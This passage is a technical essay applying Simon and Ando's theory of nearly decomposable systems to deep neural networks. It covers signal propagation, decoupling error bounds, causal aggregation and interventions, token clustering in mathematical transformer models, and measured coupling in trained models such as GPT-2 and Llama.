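What $c$ settles to depends on a number $\chi_1$, the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs. If $\chi_1$ is below 1, the network is in the *ordered phase*, where all inputs end up perfectly correlated. Above 1 it is in the *chaotic phase*, where even nearly identical inputs drift apart until they reach a fixed lower correlation. In the ordered phase,

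$$\xi_c = \frac{1}{-\ln \chi_1},$$

which is about 9.5 layers for $\chi_1 = 0.9$ and about 100 for $\chi_1 = 0.99$. At $\chi_1 = 1$, the boundary known as the *edge of chaos*, it is infinite. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares this divergence to physical systems near a phase transition.

So these networks do have two speeds. Schoenholz and colleagues found that $\xi_q$ stays finite and is much shorter than $\xi_c$, and they use this gap in their derivation by treating the signal size as already settled when they work out how the correlation changes. In Iwasaki and Simon's terms, they equilibrate the fast variable.

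Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training worked only when the depth was no more than about $6\,\xi_c$, or about 57 layers for $\chi_1 = 0.9$. At that depth, the correlation's distance from its fixed value has shrunk to $e^{-6}$, or about 0.25%, of its initial size. In a much deeper network, the initial similarity of two inputs has almost no effect on their final similarity, which leaves too little information to learn from. A useful network therefore has to avoid Simon and Ando's long-run equilibrium. It needs the differences within blocks to die out while the differences that matter for the answer survive, and a single depth scale for all inputs cannot distinguish the two.

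Exactly at the edge of chaos, settling is slower than exponential. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, writes $1-c$ as $\varepsilon$ (a different $\varepsilon$ from the coupling strength) and gives

$$\varepsilon_l = \frac{\varepsilon_0}{1 + \kappa\,\varepsilon_0\, l},$$

where $\kappa$ depends on how curved the activation function is. With $\kappa = 0.1$, pairs of inputs that start at 0.4 and 0.2 are at 0.080 and 0.067 after 100 layers. The gap narrows without there being any particular depth at which we could call the network settled.

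Caesar also shows why an average growth factor can mislead. Suppose each layer multiplies a squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Averaged over many networks, the squared distance stays constant, but in most networks it falls by 1% every two layers, and large growth in a few networks keeps the average up. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to an earlier layer, and their squared size follows the same random walk as a squared distance. In networks 64 units wide placed on the infinite-width edge of chaos, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output is 8% of its value at the output, although the theory for infinitely wide networks predicts no change. Explaining one trained network therefore requires that network's own product of Jacobians, which may be far from the average.

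### How far weak links can go in a short pass

The bound below limits how wrong a network's result can be after $L$ layers if we delete the links between blocks. Simon and Ando's theory doesn't cover this case. The bound applies a standard inequality about chains of maps in a new setting, a network divided into blocks.

Let $x$ be a block's state in the full network and $\tilde x$ its state in the network with the links cut. Write $G_l(x, z)$ for the block's next state when the rest of the network is in state $z$, and $g_l(x)$ for its next state without the links. We need two assumptions. First, in one layer the other blocks together change this block by at most $\varepsilon$, for every state that occurs. Second, the block magnifies an incoming error by at most $K$. If $e_l$ is the largest gap in any block after $l$ layers, then

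$$e_{l+1} \le \|G_l(x,z) - g_l(x)\| + \|g_l(x) - g_l(\tilde x)\| \le \varepsilon + K e_l.$$

The first term is the new error from cutting this layer's links, and the second is the old error passing through the layer. Both networks start from the same input, so $e_0 = 0$. After one layer the error is at most $\varepsilon$, after two at most $\varepsilon(1 + K)$, and after $L$ layers

$$e_L \le \varepsilon\,(1 + K + \dots + K^{L-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{K^L - 1}{K - 1},$$

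or $L\varepsilon$ when $K = 1$. The layers can be nonlinear and all different, and no eigenvalues appear.

| Magnification per layer, K | Error bound after 12 layers | Error bound after 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.2ε | 9.7ε |
| 1 | 12ε | 32ε |
| 1.1 | 21ε | 201ε |
| 1.5 | 257ε | about 863,000ε |

A small number of layers can therefore justify cutting weak links, even without time-scale separation. If $K$ is near 1 and $\varepsilon$ is a thousandth of the size of the signal, the decoupling error after 32 layers is at most about 3%. With the same $\varepsilon$ but $K = 1.5$, the error bound is too large to be useful.

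Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, prove a more general version for a different purpose, which is to certify that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer. In their lemma each layer $l$ has its own error $\delta^l$ and its own magnification $\alpha^l$:

$$e^L \le \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big(\prod_{r=l+1}^{L} \alpha^r\Big)\,\delta^l.$$

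In this form, the effect of cutting a link depends on where the link is. If each layer multiplies incoming errors by 1.1, an error from the first of 32 layers is 19 times larger when it reaches the output, while an error from the last layer arrives unchanged. If the factor is 0.9, less than 4% of the first layer's error is left. Cutting a weak link early in the network can therefore be much riskier than cutting an equally weak one near the end if layers magnify errors, or much safer if they shrink them.

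The bound is a worst case, reached when every error points the same way and every layer stretches it by the full $K$. If $K = 1$ and the errors point in random, unrelated directions, their sum grows as the square root of the depth, which gives about $5.7\varepsilon$ after 32 layers instead of $32\varepsilon$. In the four-state example, where $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the bound for 32 steps is 0.64, and the marker's actual chance of having left its block is about 0.24.

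How large $K$ is in a transformer is partly a matter of design. The residual connection passes every incoming error on unchanged, so $K$ starts from 1, and the layer's own contribution pushes it up or down. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculates the average growth of small changes in untrained transformers. In the usual design, which rescales each vector before attention and before the MLP, the squared size of a change grows as a power of the number of layers. The exponent is

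$$\zeta = \frac{\tfrac12\sigma_{21}^2}{\tfrac12\sigma_{21}^2 + \sigma_{OV}^2},$$

where $\sigma_{21}$ sets the scale of the initial MLP weights and $\sigma_{OV}$ that of the attention weights. For the standard starting weights of the image model in Alekseev's experiments, this comes to 2/3. The length of a change then grows only as the cube root of depth, so ten times as many layers make it about 2.2 times as long.

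At that average rate, an error from layer $l$ is about $(L/l)^{1/3}$ times larger when it reaches the output. The errors from 32 layers add up to about $45\varepsilon$, which is not much worse than $K = 1$. Some recent designs replace the rescaling step with a tanh-like function, which makes the squared size grow like $e^{\sqrt{l/\lambda}}$ for some constant $\lambda$, faster than any power of the depth.

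Alekseev compared the theory with a 128-layer image transformer, and in the middle and deep layers the prediction was typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured value. But these are averages over random weights and directions, so they don't provide the guarantee that the worst-case bound requires. Training can also change the results, so the Jacobians of trained networks have to be measured.

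### Replacing a block by one number

After we cut the links, each block still has its full state, which may be hundreds of numbers. A high-level variable such as $S_1 = x + y$ is a single number, so we also need to know what happens to the rest of the state.

Split a block's state into the aggregate $y$, which the abstraction map keeps, and a remainder $d$, which it discards. In the simplest linear case, a layer does this:

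$$y_{l+1} = y_l + b_l\, d_l, \qquad d_{l+1} = c_l\, d_l.$$

The coefficient $b_l$ says how much the layer uses the discarded part, and $c_l$ says how much of that part survives. An aggregate model that sets $d$ to zero has an error after $L$ layers of

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} b_l\,(c_{l-1}\cdots c_1 c_0)\, d_0.$$

The coupling strength $\varepsilon$ does not appear in this sum, so the aggregation error can be large even with no links between blocks. Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the error either, since the first term is $b_0 d_0$. To make the error small, either the layers must shrink the discarded differences before anything uses them, or later layers must never read them.

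That leaves three possible substitutes for slow time. They do different jobs, which small examples make plain.

*Short depth* limits the decoupling error. Let two blocks hold one number each, with

$$u_{l+1} = u_l + 0.01\,v_l, \qquad v_{l+1} = v_l + 0.01\,u_l.$$

Nothing happens inside the blocks, so there is no fast settling to contrast with slow exchange. If $u = 1$ and $v = 0$ at the start, $v$ is 0.12 after 12 layers, so a model without the links is off by 0.12 on a scale of 1. After 300 layers $v$ would be 9.9, and the model without the links would be useless.

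*Contraction* is the nearest thing to the theorem's own mechanism. Let a block hold two numbers, and let each layer move them towards each other:

$$x_1' = 0.75\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2, \qquad x_2' = 0.25\,x_1 + 0.75\,x_2.$$

Each layer keeps the mean the same and halves the difference, so passing through several layers has the same effect as waiting several hours in Simon's building. If the block starts at 14 and 22, then after four layers it holds 17.75 and 18.25. A later layer that uses only $x_1$ gets 17.75 where the aggregate model has 18, an error of 0.25. Using $x_1$ at the start would have given an error of 4.

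It is enough for two runs with the same aggregate to end up with nearly the same remainder, because the remainder can then be predicted from the aggregate. The remainder does not have to shrink to zero, and the layers can push it towards a different place each time. Simon and Ando's blocks settle into fixed proportions, but a network's blocks could settle into proportions that change from layer to layer.

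Contraction cannot undo a reading that has already happened, which is why the early gap in the four-state example lasted so long.

*Selective reading* does not need the block to settle. If the block again starts at 14 and 22, but each layer doubles the difference while preserving the mean, the two numbers are −46 and 82 after four layers. A next layer that uses only $0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$ still gets exactly 18, as it would after any number of layers. Lumpability, the condition that made the aggregate of a Markov chain exact, works the same way. But the cancellation has to be accurate. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the same layer gets 16.72, because the mismatch multiplies a difference that has grown to 128. Selective reading works best when the layers also shrink the difference, or at least don't increase it.

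A designer can sometimes guarantee selective reading. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, describes a model that takes a point in space, computes its distance from the origin, and passes only that distance to an MLP. The MLP's errors affect how the prediction changes with distance, but they can't make it depend on the angle, because the MLP never receives the angle. Rocha and colleagues generalise this into a rule that a quantity inherits limits only from the learned components on the path that computes it. They also give a version of the accumulated-error bound, and warn that an error of one part in ten thousand may be invisible after one stage but not after twenty. If a network wasn't designed this way, we have to find out whether its later layers ignore the remainder.

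The addition network could work by either route. For $S_1 = x + y$ to be a valid high-level variable, the inputs (4, 5) and (3, 6) must have the same effect on everything after $L_1$. This could happen because earlier layers have removed the difference between the pairs, leaving almost the same vector at $L_1$, or because the vectors differ a great deal but only in directions that no later layer uses.

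### Interventions can undo the settling

In each example so far, the system runs without intervention once it has started. Simon and Ando's theorem also describes this case, and one number can describe a block because the block has had time to settle. But a causal abstraction must also be accurate when someone changes a variable partway through.

In the building, suppose a room has settled at 20 degrees and we want to set its temperature to 18. We could bring every cubicle to 18, or bring half of them to 14 and half to 22. Both count as setting the aggregate variable to 18. But the second puts the room in a state it would never have reached on its own at that stage, and we have to wait again for the cubicles to even out. A forward pass may not have enough layers left for that. If each layer halves the difference and we intervene with two layers to go, a quarter of the difference remains at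 the output.

Philosophers and statisticians know this problem from medicine. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use a made-up example in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if one is high and the other low. The example's numbers imply a heart disease rate of about 48% in the whole population.

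If we set someone's total cholesterol to medium with high HDL and low LDL, their probability of heart disease is 0.1, but with low HDL and high LDL it is 0.8. The instruction to set the total to medium is therefore ambiguous, and the intervention could help or harm. A randomised trial of a single drug would produce one clear number, but the results wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on the total would have had the opposite effect on heart disease.

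Their second example changes only the disease. Its probability now depends on the total alone, so setting the total to medium gives 0.3 whichever way this is done. This is selective reading, and it holds only for that disease. Another illness in the example depends only on HDL, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so setting the total still has no definite effect on that illness. Similarly, a variable in a network can be a good summary for one later computation and a bad one for another.

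The other solution would be contraction. If the body quickly converted the two kinds of cholesterol into each other until they reached a fixed ratio, it wouldn't matter for long which one the drug had changed. Having few layers doesn't help here, because the ambiguity is there from the first step.

Spirtes and Scheines point out that the second example relies on special parameter values, because two different mixtures have to produce exactly the same risk. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, also treat ambiguity as the normal case. They ask how a shop's total revenue depends on the total number of items sold when it sells two products at prices $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Unless the prices are equal, the question has no answer until we say which product's sales change.

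Suppose two shops have the same sales records. Each sells two products, priced at 1 and 3, whose sales are independent and vary equally. Both owners run a real experiment to find out how much an extra sale brings in. One changes total sales in the usual mix and gets an average of 2. The other advertises only the second product and gets 3.

Zhu and colleagues propose a convention, the *natural* intervention, which sets the aggregate and then draws the detailed state from those that normally go with that value. Under this convention, if nothing else influences both cause and effect at the detailed level, nothing confounds the aggregate relation either. They note that a gas at equilibrium needs no convention, because its detailed states have the same distribution whether someone has measured the volume or set it. The distributions match because contraction has had plenty of time to finish.

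Interchange interventions are close to natural interventions when they swap a whole block and take their source inputs from ordinary data. The inserted vector then includes the remainder that normally accompanies its aggregate. If the block had settled by that layer in the source run, it is already settled when inserted into the base run.

Even when we swap a whole block, its combination with the other blocks can be new, because they keep their values from the base input. Swapping only part of a block is riskier. Suppose every input gives a block two equal numbers, and we copy just the first from a source run, where both are 22, into a base run, where both are 14. The block then holds 22 and 14, a pair that no input produces, and its mean is 18, which neither run had. The interchange might then fail because of this unusual state, or succeed through a route that the network doesn't normally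 use.

The result of a natural intervention also depends on the population. In the first cholesterol example, 20% of people have high HDL, and a natural intervention that sets total cholesterol to medium gives a heart disease rate of about 61%. If 50% had high HDL and the biology stayed the same, the rate would be 38%. Similarly, high interchange intervention accuracy on one set of inputs can depend on which remainders are common in that set. The accuracy may drop on inputs where other remainders are common, even with the same network weights.

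## Mathematical models in which token positions form slow clusters

Attention updates each token's vector by adding a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, which tends to pull the tokens together. Over many layers, this could produce the contraction that a block needs. Mathematicians have studied this effect in a transformer simplified enough for proofs, where the token positions gather into groups. These groups are candidates for Simon and Ando's blocks.

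### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, set out the model that most later papers use. Depth becomes a continuous time $t$. The vector at each position always has length 1, so each token is a point on a sphere. Token $i$ of $n$ moves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \mathbf{P}^{\perp}_{x_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^n A_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_j\rangle}}{\sum_{k=1}^n e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_k\rangle}}.$$

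The inner product $\langle x_i, x_j\rangle$ is the cosine of the angle between two tokens, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$, and these shares add up to 1. The projection $\mathbf{P}^{\perp}_{x_i}$ removes the part of the average that points along $x_i$. The remaining movement is tangent to the sphere, which keeps the token on it, much as the rescaling step does in a real transformer.

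The number $\beta$ sets how selective attention is. At $\beta = 0$ each token attends equally to all the others, and at large $\beta$ it attends almost only to its nearest neighbours.

A trained attention layer has three learned matrices. The query and key matrices, $Q$ and $K$, determine which tokens attend to which, and the value matrix $V$ transforms the information passed between them. The simplest version of the model has a single attention head and no MLP, and sets all three matrices to the identity, so each token moves towards the tokens it already resembles.

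If there are only two tokens, at an angle $\theta$, the equation gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{2\sin\theta}{1 + e^{\beta(1-\cos\theta)}}.$$

Dividing this speed by the size of the gap gives a rate per unit of time:

| Angle between the tokens | Rate of closing, β = 4 | Rate of closing, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 60° | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| 90° | 0.023 | 0.00006 |

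The rate at 10 degrees is about 42 times the rate at 90 degrees when $\beta = 4$, and about 16,000 times when $\beta = 10$. Increasing $\beta$ barely changes the coupling between tokens that are already close, but it nearly eliminates the coupling between distant ones, where its strength is roughly $e^{-\beta(1-\cos\theta)}$.

### Gathering, waiting and merging

If the model runs forever, all the tokens almost always end up at one point. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews the proof, which covers every $\beta \ge 0$ when the vectors have at least three dimensions. Before the tokens reach that point, they can quickly form *metastable clusters*, which persist for a long time before they merge.

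Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove this for tokens that start in well-separated groups. Each group starts inside a small cap on the sphere. Let $r$ be 1 minus the cosine of the angle from the cap's centre to its edge, and let $\alpha$ be the largest cosine between points in different caps after every cap has doubled its $r$. The theorem requires $r < 1/16$ and

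$$1 - \alpha - 8r - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{2n^2}{r} > 0.$$

Then there are two times, $T_1$ and $T_2$, with

$$T_1 \le 2n\,e^{8r\beta} + e\,n\,\lambda\,\frac{\beta^2}{\beta-1}, \qquad T_2 \ge \frac{r}{n}\,e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}.$$

Each token stays in its doubled cap until $T_2$. Between $T_1$ and $T_2$, the squared distance between any two tokens in a group is at most $2e^{-\lambda\beta}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant somewhat smaller than $1-\alpha$.

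For five tokens with $\beta = 20$, $r = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the tokens in each group are within 0.01 of each other by time 193 at the latest, and they stay together until at least time 970,000. If the caps don't shrink as $\beta$ grows, the bound on $T_1$ also grows exponentially, though Geshkovski and colleagues think a better proof could improve it.

They also simulated five tokens on a circle at $\beta = 4$. Two clusters formed by about time 9 and lasted until about time 356. Five tokens at $\beta = 4$ can't meet the separation condition, even if the groups start on opposite sides of the circle, so clusters can form and last in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

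The theorem assumes the groups already exist. *Emergence of Meta-Stable Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) studies how groups form when $N$ tokens start at independent, uniformly random points. It uses a version of the model that divides by $N$ instead of by the sum of the attention weights.

Placing $N$ tokens at random leaves ripples of size about $N^{-1/2}$ in their density. On a circle, a ripple with $k$ peaks grows exponentially at its own rate, and the fastest-growing ripple comes to dominate. In the *linear phase* it grows to about $N^{-1/4}$, and in the *quasi-linear phase* it reaches a size that doesn't depend on $N$. Both phases take time proportional to $\ln N$, so going from 10,000 tokens to a million makes them only 50% longer.

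For large $\beta$, the dominant ripple has about $\sqrt{\beta}$ peaks. Bruno and colleagues prove that, as $N$ goes to infinity, the density keeps this regular pattern over any fixed stretch of time afterwards. They assume without proof that each peak then collapses to a single point. Their simulations with 10,000 tokens support this assumption, producing three clusters at $\beta = 5$ and four at $\beta = 7$.

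The two theorems cannot be applied in sequence, because Bruno and colleagues' bounds guarantee only loose clusters and the other theorem requires tighter ones, as Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) point out in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*.

Cluster lifetime grows exponentially with $\beta$ if the spacing between clusters stays fixed, but tokens that start at random form more clusters at higher $\beta$, and these are closer together. With $\sqrt{\beta}$ evenly spaced clusters on a circle, the exponent $\beta(1-\cos\theta)$ levels off at $2\pi^2$, or about 20, as $\beta$ grows. The coupling between neighbouring clusters therefore stops falling at about three parts in a billion, which is still very weak.

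### A cluster's centre as the aggregate variable

This theory comes closer to Simon and Ando's four stages than other theories about transformers. Tokens first gather within their groups, while the other groups have little effect on them. By $T_1$, each group has reached short-run equilibrium. The groups then move as units and merge into a single point, the long-run equilibrium. The lower bound on $T_2$ is also proportional to $e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}$, the inverse of the coupling strength, as expected for the slow exchange between weakly linked blocks.

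A cluster's centre corresponds to a room's temperature. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) writes each token's small displacement from the centre as $\delta_i = \bar\delta + \xi_i$. The mean $\bar\delta$ is the aggregate, which moves the whole cluster. The $\xi_i$, which sum to zero, are the remainder and describe the spread within the cluster.

The spread has little effect on the attention weights. Two tokens whose displacements differ by 0.1 have an inner product of 0.995 instead of 1, so attention within the cluster stays almost uniform. The $\xi_i$ sum to zero, so their effects on a token outside the cluster cancel to first order. The model therefore has both contraction and approximate selective reading.

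Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, treat each cluster as one particle. If cluster $a$ has centre $c_a$ and contains $m_a$ tokens, the aggregate model is

$$\frac{dc_a}{dt} = \mathbf{P}^{\perp}_{c_a}\left(\frac{\sum_b m_b\,e^{\beta\langle c_a, c_b\rangle}\,c_b}{\sum_b m_b\,e^{\beta\langle c_a, c_b\rangle}}\right).$$

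This equation is exact if the tokens in each cluster coincide, because tokens at the same point move together. The equation serves the same purpose as Simon and Ando's aggregate matrix, with one vector per cluster.

For large $\beta$, the closest pair of clusters merges while the rest barely move. If $\beta = 10$ and the closest pair has a cosine of 0.5, it merges in a time of order $e^5$, or about 150. At the same $\beta$, a pair at right angles takes a time of order $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

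The coupling between two clusters grows as they approach each other, whereas Simon and Ando's links have a fixed strength. Two clusters therefore merge suddenly after a long wait, and the aggregate model then needs one fewer variable. In the 2024 paper by Geshkovski and colleagues, a measure of how concentrated the tokens are rises in steps, with long flat stretches between mergers.

The 2025 paper also allows more general matrices. The tokens first collapse onto a subspace determined by $VK^{\top}Q$, in a time that doesn't depend on $\beta$. Clusters then form over a time proportional to $\beta$ and merge over a time exponential in $\beta$. Bruno and colleagues prove the first phase for any invertible matrices. The later phases need much stronger assumptions, and the links between the phases are not yet rigorous. A negative $V$ makes the tokens spread out instead of forming clusters.

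### What causal masking changes

GPT-2 uses *causal masking*, which means that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. With this masking, the sum in the model runs over $j \le i$, so the first token attends only to itself. If $V$ is the identity, the first token never moves. Karagodin and colleagues prove that in this case, for any fixed $Q$ and $K$ and almost every starting arrangement, all the other tokens converge to its position.

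Causal masking also makes the aggregate model inexact. Two tokens at the same point on the sphere but at different places in the text have different predecessors, so they can move apart. A cluster's mean is no longer the natural aggregate variable, because later tokens move toward earlier ones.

Karagodin and colleagues suggest using certain early tokens as the centres. They compare choosing these tokens to a problem that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi studied, in which cars arrive one at a time and park only where there is enough room. A *Rényi center* is a token that starts farther than a set distance from every earlier Rényi center. A *strong* Rényi center starts farther than this distance from every earlier token.

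On a circle, strong centres at a distance of $c/\sqrt{\beta}$ from all earlier tokens stay nearly still for a time of order $e^{c^2/2}$. If $c$ grows with $\beta$, that time grows exponentially with a power of $\beta$.

In a simulation of 200 tokens at $\beta = 64$, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and persisted until at least time 500. The strong centres hardly moved but didn't account for all the clusters. The ordinary centres accounted for more, but some drifted and merged. Karagodin and colleagues had to hold the centres fixed to prove that the centres attract the remaining tokens, and they didn't bound how long this takes, so metastable clustering under causal masking is still unproved.

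The one-way influence resembles Ando and Fisher's nearly decomposable systems, where only the links in one direction have to be weak. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) shows that the matrix of small changes has blocks only on and below its diagonal, with one row of blocks per token, so its eigenvalues are those of the diagonal blocks. These eigenvalues need not be zero, because a token's position affects its own later movement, whereas they were all zero when we stacked the layers of a network into one system.

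Token behavior is more complicated when $V$ is not the identity. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that if $V$ has distinct positive eigenvalues, every token ends up at either $\xi$ or $-\xi$, where $\xi$ is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Two papers from November 2026 test this conjecture.

*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it in which the weights may change with depth, as long as they converge to fixed values. If all the earlier tokens have converged to the two points, the next token comes arbitrarily close to one of them again and again, except on a single path. The proof requires a symmetric $V$ whose eigenvectors do not change with depth and a special block structure in $Q^{\top}K$. Nguyen and colleagues say that trained transformers are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions exactly.

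Yi disproves the conjecture in its general form. In the counterexample, $V$ multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3. The first token is at $(1, 0)$ and the second is at $(-4/5, 3/5)$. The second token gives one third of its attention to the first and two thirds to itself, so the average that it receives is

$$\tfrac13(8, 0) + \tfrac23\left(-\tfrac{32}{5}, \tfrac95\right) = 2\left(-\tfrac45, \tfrac35\right).$$

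This points exactly along the token's own direction, so the token doesn't move. The position is also stable, and about 38% of 20,000 random starts ended in such an arrangement. A second example has three stable clusters, all at least 90 degrees apart.

These clusters never merge, even though they are strongly coupled. The second token gives a third of its attention to the first, but it does not move because two strong pulls on it balance. Separate clusters in a network are therefore not enough to show weak coupling.

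### Fixed weights and shifting blocks

Most of these models use the same weight matrices at every depth. If the weights change with depth, a token can stay between the places where it would otherwise settle. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to a ball on a hill whose top moves back and forth quickly enough that the ball never rolls down either side.

Most of the models also leave out the MLP, although *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* (2026) lists extensions to MLPs, several attention heads and random noise. Bruno and colleagues (2024) expect the choice of MLP to have a dramatic effect. An MLP gives identical tokens the same output, but if it magnifies small differences faster than attention shrinks them, the clusters never become tight.

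The placement of the rescaling step affects how quickly tokens cluster. The basic model rescales the vectors after attention, but GPT and LLaMA models do so before it. Rigollet reports that, in a simplified case where all pairs of tokens are at the same angle, one minus the cosine of that angle eventually shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ when rescaling comes after attention and like $1/t^2$ when it comes before. Slower settling inside a cluster leaves less time-scale separation.

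In the same simplified case, blocks may not form at all. In very high dimensions, random tokens are nearly at right angles to one another, so they start almost equally spaced. If they are exactly equally spaced, they stay that way and all come together at once, without forming separate clusters first. Any blocks would have to come from structure in the text or the weights, such as a $V$ that first squeezes the tokens into a few dimensions.

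Even if blocks form, they depend on the input. The walls of Simon's building are fixed, but positions 3 and 7 might share a cluster in one sentence and not in another. A constructive abstraction assigns the same positions to a high-level variable for every input, so "the centre of the first cluster" cannot be such a variable. Interchange interventions have the same problem. If we copy the vectors at positions 3 and 7 from a sentence where those vectors are far apart into one where they share a cluster, we break up the block we meant to move.

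The method of identifying clusters also matters. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026), which studies tokens that push one another away, compares grouping by direction with grouping by attention. In one final state, grouping by attention gave 25 clusters and grouping by direction gave 33, because four groups of three tokens attended to one another without pointing the same way. Conversely, if very many tokens point in the same direction, each gives every other token only a tiny share of its attention, so a fixed attention cutoff would count them all as isolated. Simon and Ando's theorem depends on how strongly the groups influence each other, which can't be determined from direction alone.

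### Whether a few dozen layers are enough

*Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (2025) also finds metastability in a model with separate layers, so these results do not depend on continuous time. To compare the times with real depths, suppose that a layer adds $\eta$ times the attention average to a token and then rescales the result to length 1. At large $\beta$, the average is about as long as the token, so the rescaling divides the sideways movement by about $1 + \eta$. One layer then covers about $\eta/(1+\eta)$ units of the model's time, which is always less than one unit and is half a unit when $\eta = 1$.

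At that rate, the two clusters in the five-token simulation would form after about 18 layers and last until about layer 700. A network with a few dozen layers would end while the clusters were still separate, which is when describing each cluster with a single variable works best.

Clusters take more layers to form in larger simulations. With 10,000 random tokens on a circle at $\beta = 5$, the leading ripple roughly doubles per unit of time under the usual attention weights. It takes about 7 units, or 14 layers, to become large, and the peaks must still collapse after that. The causal simulation with 200 tokens took up to 150 units, or about 300 layers, to form its clusters. Nguyen and colleagues used 200 layers in one set of simulations and 5,000 in another. Whether a real forward pass has enough layers therefore depends on $\beta$, the tokens' starting positions and how far each layer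 moves them.

Geshkovski and colleagues (2023) compared their mathematical model with a trained network, ALBERT XLarge v2. They fed the network one random paragraph from Wikipedia and plotted the inner products between all pairs of tokens at different layers. More and more pairs had values near 1 as depth increased, up to the 24th and last layer. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so the researchers could keep applying those weights past layer 24, and the clustering was stronger by layer 48.

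ALBERT's tokens can draw together within 24 layers even though ALBERT has MLPs and several attention heads, which the mathematical model omits. But if the tokens had been in a long metastable phase at layer 24, another 24 layers should have changed little. The tokens may still have been gathering, or their clusters may already have been merging, and we can't determine which from the inner products alone. ALBERT is closer to the mathematical model than GPT-2 is, because it shares its weights across layers and has no causal mask.

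## Measurements of coupling in trained networks

Researchers have examined trained networks' weights, the derivatives of their layers and their attention patterns to estimate how strongly the parts of a network influence one another, without changing what the networks compute. ALBERT's inner products can't show the strength of this influence.

### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned image classifiers into graphs. Each neuron is a node, and the absolute value of the weight between two neurons is the strength of their link. An algorithm then sorts the neurons into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with a low *normalized cut*:

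$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

$W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total link strength of all its neurons. Dividing the normalized cut by $k$ gives roughly the share of link strength that leaves a group. A group can contain neurons from every layer, so the groups would run side by side through the network.

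Filan and colleagues trained small networks on two image datasets, pruned 90% of the weights and split the neurons into ten groups. On average, 65% to 71% of a group's link strength went to other groups, compared with 73% or 74% when they shuffled the weights within each layer. Of the 40 trained networks, 39 had a lower average share than all 320 of their shuffled versions.

Training creates groups, but the links between them are far from weak. These groups send out about twice as much as they keep, whereas in the four-state example $a_1$ sent 0.02 to the other block and 0.30 to its neighbour. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper on the method, calls such networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". When Filan and colleagues added a training penalty to encourage separate groups, the share of link strength leaving its group in pruned networks fell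 only from 59% to 46%, and test accuracy fell from 93% to 90%.

Weights also don't show how a network behaves on real inputs, because a large weight counts in full even if the neuron feeding it is never active. These networks were also all image classifiers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines a language model, GPT-2, and sorts its attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, into five communities according to the channels between them. About 49% of the link weight is inside the communities, 28 percentage points more than the roughly 21% expected by chance for communities of these sizes. The other half or so still crosses between communities.

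### How small changes pass through three language models

Layer Jacobians measure influence at the states a network reaches. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed them exactly for the language models Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They also analysed OLMo before training, when its weights were still random, so anything they found there comes from the architecture and not from learning.

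Fernando and Guitchounts summarise the product of successive layers' Jacobians by its *effective rank*,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. If seven of them are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 7.

Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, but the effective rank is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. The Llama calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values, so the last layer's true effective rank is probably higher than 436. In Gemma, the effective rank for all 42 layers together is 5.9.

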